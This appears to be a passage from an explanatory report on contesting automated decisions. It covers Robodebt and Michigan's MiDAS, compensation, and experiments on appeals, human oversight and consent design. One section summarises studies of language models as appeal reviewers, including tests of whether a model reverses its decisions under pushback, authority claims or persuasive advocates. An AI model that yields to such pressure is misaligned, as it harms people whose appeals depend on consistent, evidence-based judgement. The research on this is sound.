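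MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases between late 2013 and mid-2015. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that the state re-examined some of these cases and found that 93% of their fraud findings were wrong. The agency's director, Dale (2023), later acknowledged that rate. Michigan's Auditor General had separately found that only 8% of fraud findings were upheld on appeal and that the agency had never notified many of the people involved, according to Michigan Public (2016).

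As in Medicare Advantage, the results of appeals alone would not reveal the error rate. But the state reviewed decisions the computer had made, rather than appeals, and found almost the same figure. Applying 93% to all 53,633 cases would still be unsafe, because the cases the state reviewed may not have been typical.

The errors had different causes. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* reports that a data-import fault often left MiDAS without information it needed to identify fraud. Robodebt's averaging worked as its designers intended. But both systems treated a person's failure to respond as grounds for a finding against them, and in Michigan that finding was deliberate dishonesty. Two scandals cannot establish how often such rules fail, because systems that work don't prompt inquiries, but they do make it unlikely that averaging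 alone was to blame.

### Who must prove what

The rule for people who do not reply can matter more than the design of the form. Suppose the department writes to 1,000 people who owe nothing. As in the pilot, 600 do not reply. Of the 400 who do, half supply their fortnightly pay. The remaining 800 people receive false debts, 600 of them because they did not reply.

A perfect portal would help the 200 people who tried and failed, but the 600 who did not reply would still have false debts. If the department kept the bad portal but obtained pay records from the employers of everyone who did not reply, only 200 false debts would remain. Clearer letters would persuade more people to reply, but even if all 1,000 did, the bad portal would still leave 500 false debts at the same success rate.

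The changes that followed the public outcry of early 2017 support this reasoning. The responsible minister, Alan Tudge, made the system easier to use, and a staff member now had to take a step before the software averaged anyone's income. Over the next three tax years, the department still used averaging for roughly 52% to 66% of debts, lower than the earlier 76%, though the figures may not be directly comparable. The extra human step could not solve the main problem, because staff were still applying a rule that treated an average as proof.

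If someone does not reply to a letter, an officer can be required to ask the employer, as officers did before Robodebt. People who really were overpaid then could not end the case by ignoring the letters, even if there were no penalty for doing so. This is much slower. At the old rate of 20,000 files a year, the department would have needed 43 years to check 866,857 mismatches. It would have had to pick the most promising cases, but the Commission thought the department's earlier reviews had probably already found most of the money.

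A government can reasonably ask people for evidence that they hold and knew they had to keep. Under Robodebt, the department required evidence that many people no longer had and that it could obtain itself. France's 1978 law generally put the burden of proof on the organisation instead, but only when someone asked for a correction. A fair rule for when someone doesn't reply also protects people who never receive the letter.

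### Why successful appeals did not stop the scheme

On 8 March 2017, Professor Terry Carney, a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled that averaged tax data could not prove a debt. He ordered the department to recalculate one person's debt from fortnightly pay records, using its legal powers to obtain them. The department's lawyers found no error of law in the ruling. The department did not appeal, but it kept averaging other people's incomes for another 32 months.

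It could do so partly because the tribunal did not publish decisions at this level. Someone with an identical debt had no easy way to learn of Carney's ruling, and even the tribunal member hearing her case might not know of it. The department did not tell either of them. It also considered itself free to reject his reasoning in other cases because some tribunal members had decided differently.

The government also had reason to accept individual losses quietly, because giving way in one case did it little harm, while an appeal might have produced a public ruling against the whole scheme. In 2018 the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the welfare law, dropped an appeal against another adverse decision. A government lawyer had noted that the appeal would make the question of legality public.

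Outside scrutiny might have ended this pattern, but officials misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government. They withheld 2014 legal advice that cast doubt on averaging, then falsely claimed to have adjusted the scheme in response to it.

The government tried to avoid a ruling in court as well. A woman named Masterton sued in February 2019, and five days later the department recalculated her debt. Her case still achieved more than the tribunal victories, because it made the government's lawyers examine the legal basis of averaging. They recommended asking the Solicitor-General for an opinion, which arrived in September. In November the government announced that it would no longer raise debts based solely on averages.

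The Commission concluded that individual review "could make no impression" on a failure of this size. In the Medicare example, more appeals would have corrected more mistakes, but each successful appeal against Robodebt left in place the rule that was creating new mistakes. The Commission therefore recommended that the government track important tribunal rulings, report them to senior officials and publish them. Services Australia, the department's successor, says the government accepted all the recommendations at least in principle.

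### Refunds and compensation

In 2020 the government decided to cancel every debt based wholly or partly on averaging, whether or not the person had challenged it. It refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people, nearly $2,000 each on average, and wrote off debts totalling $1.751 billion. The scheme was supposed to save $4.77 billion. The Commission estimated that it saved about $406 million and cost $971 million to run and wind up, a net loss of $565 million.

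The government also settled a class action for $112 million, before the Commission uncovered what officials knew. In June 2026 a judge approved a further settlement of $548.5 million, including $475 million in compensation for about 125,000 people, or $3,800 each on average. SBS News puts the total cost at more than $2.4 billion, which is roughly the sum of the cancelled debts and the two settlements.

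Parliament passed the law for these payments in September, according to OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026). The law exempts the compensation from tax and from the income tests for benefits, according to AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. Without that exemption, a payment for a false welfare debt might have reduced the recipient's current benefits.

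Unlike the cancellation of debts, the new compensation goes only to people who registered a claim. About three times as many people received refunds, but the two groups may have been eligible on different terms, so the difference does not measure how many people missed out by not registering.

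## Experiments on appeals, human review and refusal buttons

The Medicare Advantage records show how many patients challenged a denial, but not how many more would have challenged one with a simpler form, or whether other reviewers would have decided better. Experiments can answer these questions by randomly assigning people to different versions of a procedure. Researchers have measured three outcomes: whether people feel fairly treated, whether they use the procedure, and whether it corrects wrong decisions. Most experiments cover only one of these, and a design that makes people feel more fairly treated may still leave wrong decisions uncorrected.

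### Appeals decided by a language model

Some of the newest experiments use a language model as the reviewer. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, the same simulated appeal in an international war crimes case that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The case came in four versions, which differed in whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent and in how sympathetic the defendant seemed, which was legally irrelevant.

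GPT-4o applied the precedent correctly and ignored the sympathetic details. Students in the earlier experiment had also ignored them, but the judges had not. There were only about eight judges for each version, so it is uncertain how much the details influenced them. The result is still encouraging for someone who has a strong case but makes a bad impression. It is less relevant where the law takes personal circumstances into account, as when an official decides whether to waive a family's benefit debt because of hardship.

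A language model might also change its decision merely because someone pushes back. *Stability vs. Manipulability* (2026) describes a test for this. A model chooses the better of two chatbot answers to each of 100 prompts. The researchers then repeat the original request, ask the model neutrally to reconsider, or challenge its choice with doubts, claims of authority or evidence.

The neutral request is a useful comparison because a model may change its answer even when given no argument. If it reversed 12 of 100 choices when asked neutrally and 30 under pressure, the pressure would account for only 18. The researchers also have human preferences for 86 of the pairs, so they can check whether a reversal brought the model closer to people's judgement. An appeal system would need a similar check, because appeals are useless if the reviewer always changes the decision or never does.

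*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) examines how far legal decisions depend on the advocates' arguments instead of the law and facts. The researchers vary how convincing the advocates on each side usually are. If a model favours the better advocate, a refused applicant who writes badly could lose a case she would have won with professional help.

A small case study in *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (2026) suggests that a successful challenge may also improve the software. The researchers contested a decision aid's treatment recommendations for one patient. They adjusted the scores for a radiotherapy option and clarified the descriptions of two factors relevant to surgery. These changes corrected the patient's recommendations and substantially improved the system's overall results.

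After successful appeals against Robodebt, the department kept using the same rule for everyone else. The researchers already knew the right answer and deliberately chose a version of the software that performed only moderately well. In practice, someone would first have to find out whether the patient's case revealed a general fault or was an exception.

### Human reviewers and biased software

In 2023 Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested human reviewers in a much larger experiment, described in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. They asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy to choose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were 528 real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock and decided how much of a loan to repay. Each professional chose between the applicants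 in 12 pairs, and was paid according to how one of the chosen applicants had performed.

The researchers randomly assigned 460 of the professionals to decide alone, 474 to receive advice from "fair" software that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 to receive advice from software that used both. The discriminatory software strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers warned the people using it that relying on its advice might lead them to discriminate, but they followed it as often as the other group followed the fair software, and their oversight did not prevent discrimination.

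The fair software reduced gender bias but not nationality bias. Germans tended to prefer German applicants and Italians tended to prefer Italians, and people sometimes overrode fair advice to suit these preferences. In later interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and asked for better guidance on when to override the software. The European Commission's summary of the experiment (EU Policy Lab, 2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough and may perpetuate discrimination.

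This is strong evidence against relying on an employee who looks at the software's recommendation and then decides, but weaker evidence against reviewing a decision after a challenge. The professionals had authority, but unlike the better reviewer in the Uber example, they saw only the six characteristics that the discriminatory software had used and could not hear from applicants or receive anything else from them. A bank employee who receives a missing payslip has information that was not available to the software.

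An experiment at the University of Washington also found that people's decisions mirrored biased advice. According to HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, participants chose three of five job candidates to interview, and four of the five were equally qualified. The researchers simulated the AI's recommendations to control how biased they were.

In the more recent *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), people without expertise decided whether to grant or deny parole, with and without AI assistance. Explanations about fairness made their decisions fairer, which suggests that such explanations could help human reviewers. However, this was a laboratory experiment, and a parole board that could face public criticism for releasing someone might react differently.

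### Five minutes of friction on Reddit

Human review can only help people who ask for it. The best experiment on whether people complete an appeal took place on Reddit, where volunteer moderators run each community and can ban people from it. In *AppealMod*, Atreja, Im and colleagues (2023) studied 880 people who appealed against bans from r/pics, a community of more than 29 million users. The moderators, not AI, had decided on these bans.

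For four months in 2022, the researchers randomly divided people appealing bans into two groups. One group of 438 people could message the moderators as usual. The other 442 received an automated reply asking them to complete a web form about their behaviour and the community's rules, and moderators did not see a user's message until that user had finished the form. The bans were real, and nobody told the users about the experiment.

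| | Ordinary appeal | Appeal with a form |
|---|---|---|
| People who appealed | 438 | 442 |
| Appeals that moderators saw | 438 | 131 |
| Appeals that moderators answered | 263 | 105 |

The form typically took less than five minutes, but 70% of the people who had to complete it gave up. Even so, moderators lifted roughly the same number of bans in each group, 90 in total. Only 9% of the people whose first message was abusive finished the form, compared with 33% of the others.

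This is the best evidence so far that requiring some effort to appeal can be useful. The form asked for information that the moderators needed anyway, and it saved them from reading many hopeless or abusive messages. People who finished it were also more likely to get an answer. Moderators replied to 80% of the appeals they saw in that group and 60% in the other.

But most of the unfinished appeals, 259 of 311, began with a message that the researchers' software did not classify as toxic. The experiment can't show how many of these appeals deserved to succeed, because the researchers counted the moderators' decisions and did not check independently which bans were wrong. Each group also had around 45 successful appeals, few enough that chance variation could easily hide a loss of ten.

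In a pilot of the form, 11 of the 34 people who completed it said they did not know why the moderators had banned them, although the ban message had given a reason. The researchers then changed the form so that the first task was to copy in that reason. A bank could do something similar by printing its reasons for refusing a loan at the top of the appeal form.

It would be risky to use the Reddit result to justify making appeals against benefit cuts difficult. A person banned from a picture forum can give up without losing any income. Someone who cannot pay her rent has more reason to persist, but she may be too ill or anxious to do so, or unable to complete a form that seems short to a regular Reddit user. *Contestability on the Margins* looks at intermediaries who help people deal with decisions about public services. It suggests that systems ask applicants whether they want to be put in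 touch with such a helper, instead of just listing a telephone number.

### Moving the refusal button

In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020) used a browser extension to show 40 participants different cookie consent screens. Removing the refusal button from the first screen, so that refusing took an extra click, raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. Offering more detailed choices on that screen lowered consent by 8 to 20 points.

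If 50 of 100 visitors accepted cookies when both buttons were visible, an increase of that size would mean that 72 or 73 accepted once the refusal button had moved. The sample of 40 participants was small, but *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023) describes experiments with over 80,000 users that also found that layout matters. Placing the notice at the lower left of the screen, offering a choice between two options, and highlighting or preselecting answers had relatively strong effects. *Cookiescanner* (2023) mentions that a regulator fined Google €150 million over a refusal option that appeared only after a further click.

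These results support California's rule that opting out must not be harder than accepting. They do not show how many people would opt out of an automated decision, because refusing cookies usually has no downside for a visitor, while a tenant who asks for a human decision may have to wait a week. The consent experiments also do not measure whether people chose correctly, because there is no correct choice about advertising cookies.

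A small amount of control can also make people more willing to use an algorithm. In three studies in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016), participants had a financial incentive to forecast accurately and could use either their own forecasts or an algorithm's. They were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, and they performed better as a result. This was true even when the researchers severely restricted the changes allowed.

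In Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Cade Massey and Joseph Simmons discuss how to overcome 'algorithm aversion'*, one of the researchers says that people are happy to use an algorithm until they see it make mistakes, and that they then abandon it even if their own forecasts are worse.

Participants did better in these studies because the algorithm forecast better than they did. If it had been worse, the same control could have led them to use a bad forecast. They were also using the algorithm themselves, so the studies do not show how people feel when a company uses one to make decisions about them.

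### When an appeal feels fair

Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, measured how fair people thought a loan refusal was. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and analysed answers from 267 of them. Each participant read about Kim, a fictional customer whose bank had refused a loan for a house or a holiday.

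The researchers randomly varied whether the bank explained the refusal and whether software decided alone or passed uncertain cases to an employee. They also varied whether Kim had no appeal, could object and add information, or could ask a different person to make a new decision from the original information.

Participants gave ratings on a scale from −3 to 3. The chance to appeal made the procedure seem fairer, with an effect size (partial eta squared) of 0.14, which is large by the usual rule of thumb. The type of appeal accounted for 14% of the variation in ratings after setting aside the effects of the other features. Explanations had a larger effect, 0.22, on whether people thought the bank had given Kim fair information.

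Human oversight of the original decision did not detectably change how fair participants thought the procedure was. Their ratings were about seven times as likely if oversight had no effect as if it had one. This result applies only to oversight by an employee who steps in when the software is unsure. When the researchers invited comments, 75 of the 267 participants still asked for more human involvement.

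Participants did not think Kim had much say, even in the versions with an appeal. The average rating for having a voice rose from −1.84 without an appeal to −0.81 when Kim could add information and −0.65 when a new person would decide. Ratings of Kim's influence over the outcome also stayed below zero.

Participants rated the two types of appeal about equally fair, although the appeals would correct different mistakes. If Kim had mistyped an income figure, a new employee using the same form would probably refuse the loan again, but an appeal with new information could correct the figure. If the software had misjudged accurate information, a new employee would be more useful. A bank could not tell from these fairness ratings which appeal its customers needed.

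In *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants*, Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020) compared several forms of appeal with having none, in a large online experiment on content moderation. None of the appeal designs made the decisions seem fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy, or made people feel more in control.

One possible explanation is whether participants knew the result of the appeal. Atreja and colleagues point out that Vaccaro's participants wrote appeals in hypothetical cases and could not change the unwelcome decision. Participants in the loan study read that Kim could appeal but never learned whether Kim won. People may well think an appeal process is fair until they lose an appeal. The subjects and questions also differed, so we cannot tell from these two studies whether this explanation is right. If it is, promising an appeal would improve a company's ratings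 more than a typical appeal on r/pics, where about nine in ten failed.

Vaccaro's participants also objected to things that a single appeal could not change, including the use of automation, inconsistent decisions and the purpose of moderation. For a follow-up paper, *Contestability For Content Moderation*, Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues (2021) asked users to help design alternatives. The users' ideas included better representation, clearer communication and more compassion.

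Lyons and colleagues (2022) found that people choosing between review processes preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part and a quick result. In *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review*, Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023) found that people who want more control over their lives prefer human reviewers more strongly. They attribute this to people expecting to influence a human more easily.

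The judges' response to a sympathetic defendant suggests that this expectation is reasonable. That response is also a reason not to treat a preference for human review as evidence that human reviewers are more accurate. If a likeable applicant can persuade a reviewer, the reviewer may be less generous to someone with the same finances but a less appealing story.

### A button that only reassures

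The main experiments measured quite different things:

| Study | Do people feel fairly treated? | Do they use it? | Does it correct or improve decisions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yurrita and colleagues | Fairer with an appeal available | Not tested | Not tested |
| Vaccaro and colleagues | No fairer with any appeal design | Participants wrote appeals as part of the task | Appeals could not change the outcome |
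| Atreja and colleagues | Not tested | 70% gave up when they had to complete a form | Similar number of bans lifted, but no check of which were wrong |
| Nouwens and colleagues | Not tested | More people consented when refusal took longer | No correct answer |
| Dietvorst and colleagues | Not tested | More people chose an algorithm they could adjust | Forecasts improved |
| Gaudeul and colleagues | Not tested for applicants | Review was part of the task | Reviewers did not prevent discrimination |

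A company that judged designs only by how people feel about them could easily choose the wrong one. Suppose a bank refuses 1,000 applicants, 100 of them wrongly. It adds an appeal button, 200 people press it, and hurried reviewers correct two of the mistakes. Applicants may think the bank is fairer because it offers an appeal. If employees instead rechecked borderline refusals before the bank sent them out, they might correct 50 mistakes, but applicants' opinion of the bank might not change because they wouldn't know about the check.

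Vaccaro has found that control settings can work as placebos, making users more satisfied even when the settings have no effect, according to George Mason University's page *Kristen Vaccaro*. An appeal button might work the same way. It could even do harm if a refused applicant pressed it, felt she had done what she could, and never complained to a regulator.

Hypothetical cases are a weak guide to how people react to a real loss. Participants in the loan study typically spent less than eight minutes on it, and Kim's refusal did not affect their own housing. They also used an online research site, had to be highly proficient in English, and 60% had a university degree. Such a sample is likely to miss people who struggle with forms or the language.

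Research on people with real losses avoids the first problem. Are (2025), in *‘Dysfunctional’ appeals and failures of algorithmic justice*, studied users who had lost posts or accounts on Instagram and TikTok, including activists, sex workers and sex educators. The article describes barriers to recovering them and weaknesses in the appeals process that leave room for discrimination. The study was not an experiment, so it can't show how many more people would have succeeded with a different process.

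A bank could measure all three outcomes in one experiment by randomly giving refused applicants different appeal forms, all of which met the legal requirements. It would record who used the forms, ask all the refused applicants how fairly the bank had treated them, and have independent assessors recheck every refusal, including those nobody contested. Rechecking 2,000 refusals at 20 minutes each would take about 670 hours.

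### Designing a camera car that people can challenge

In *Contestable Camera Cars*, Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2023) used speculative design, which means imagining a possible system in order to discuss its consequences. They made a concept video about cars that a city uses to scan its streets with cameras and AI, and showed how the system could respond to disputes. They then interviewed 17 civil servants in a large European city about the obstacles to handling disputes this way.

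Problems came up in the interviews that an experiment with an appeal button would probably miss. A resident may object to the cameras themselves rather than to any one decision, and a faster review of her parking fine would not address that objection. A city also has to decide who represents the residents, connect their objections to its existing democratic procedures, and have enough skilled staff to change the system. The project has no control group or effect size, so it cannot show that the imagined design would correct more mistakes.
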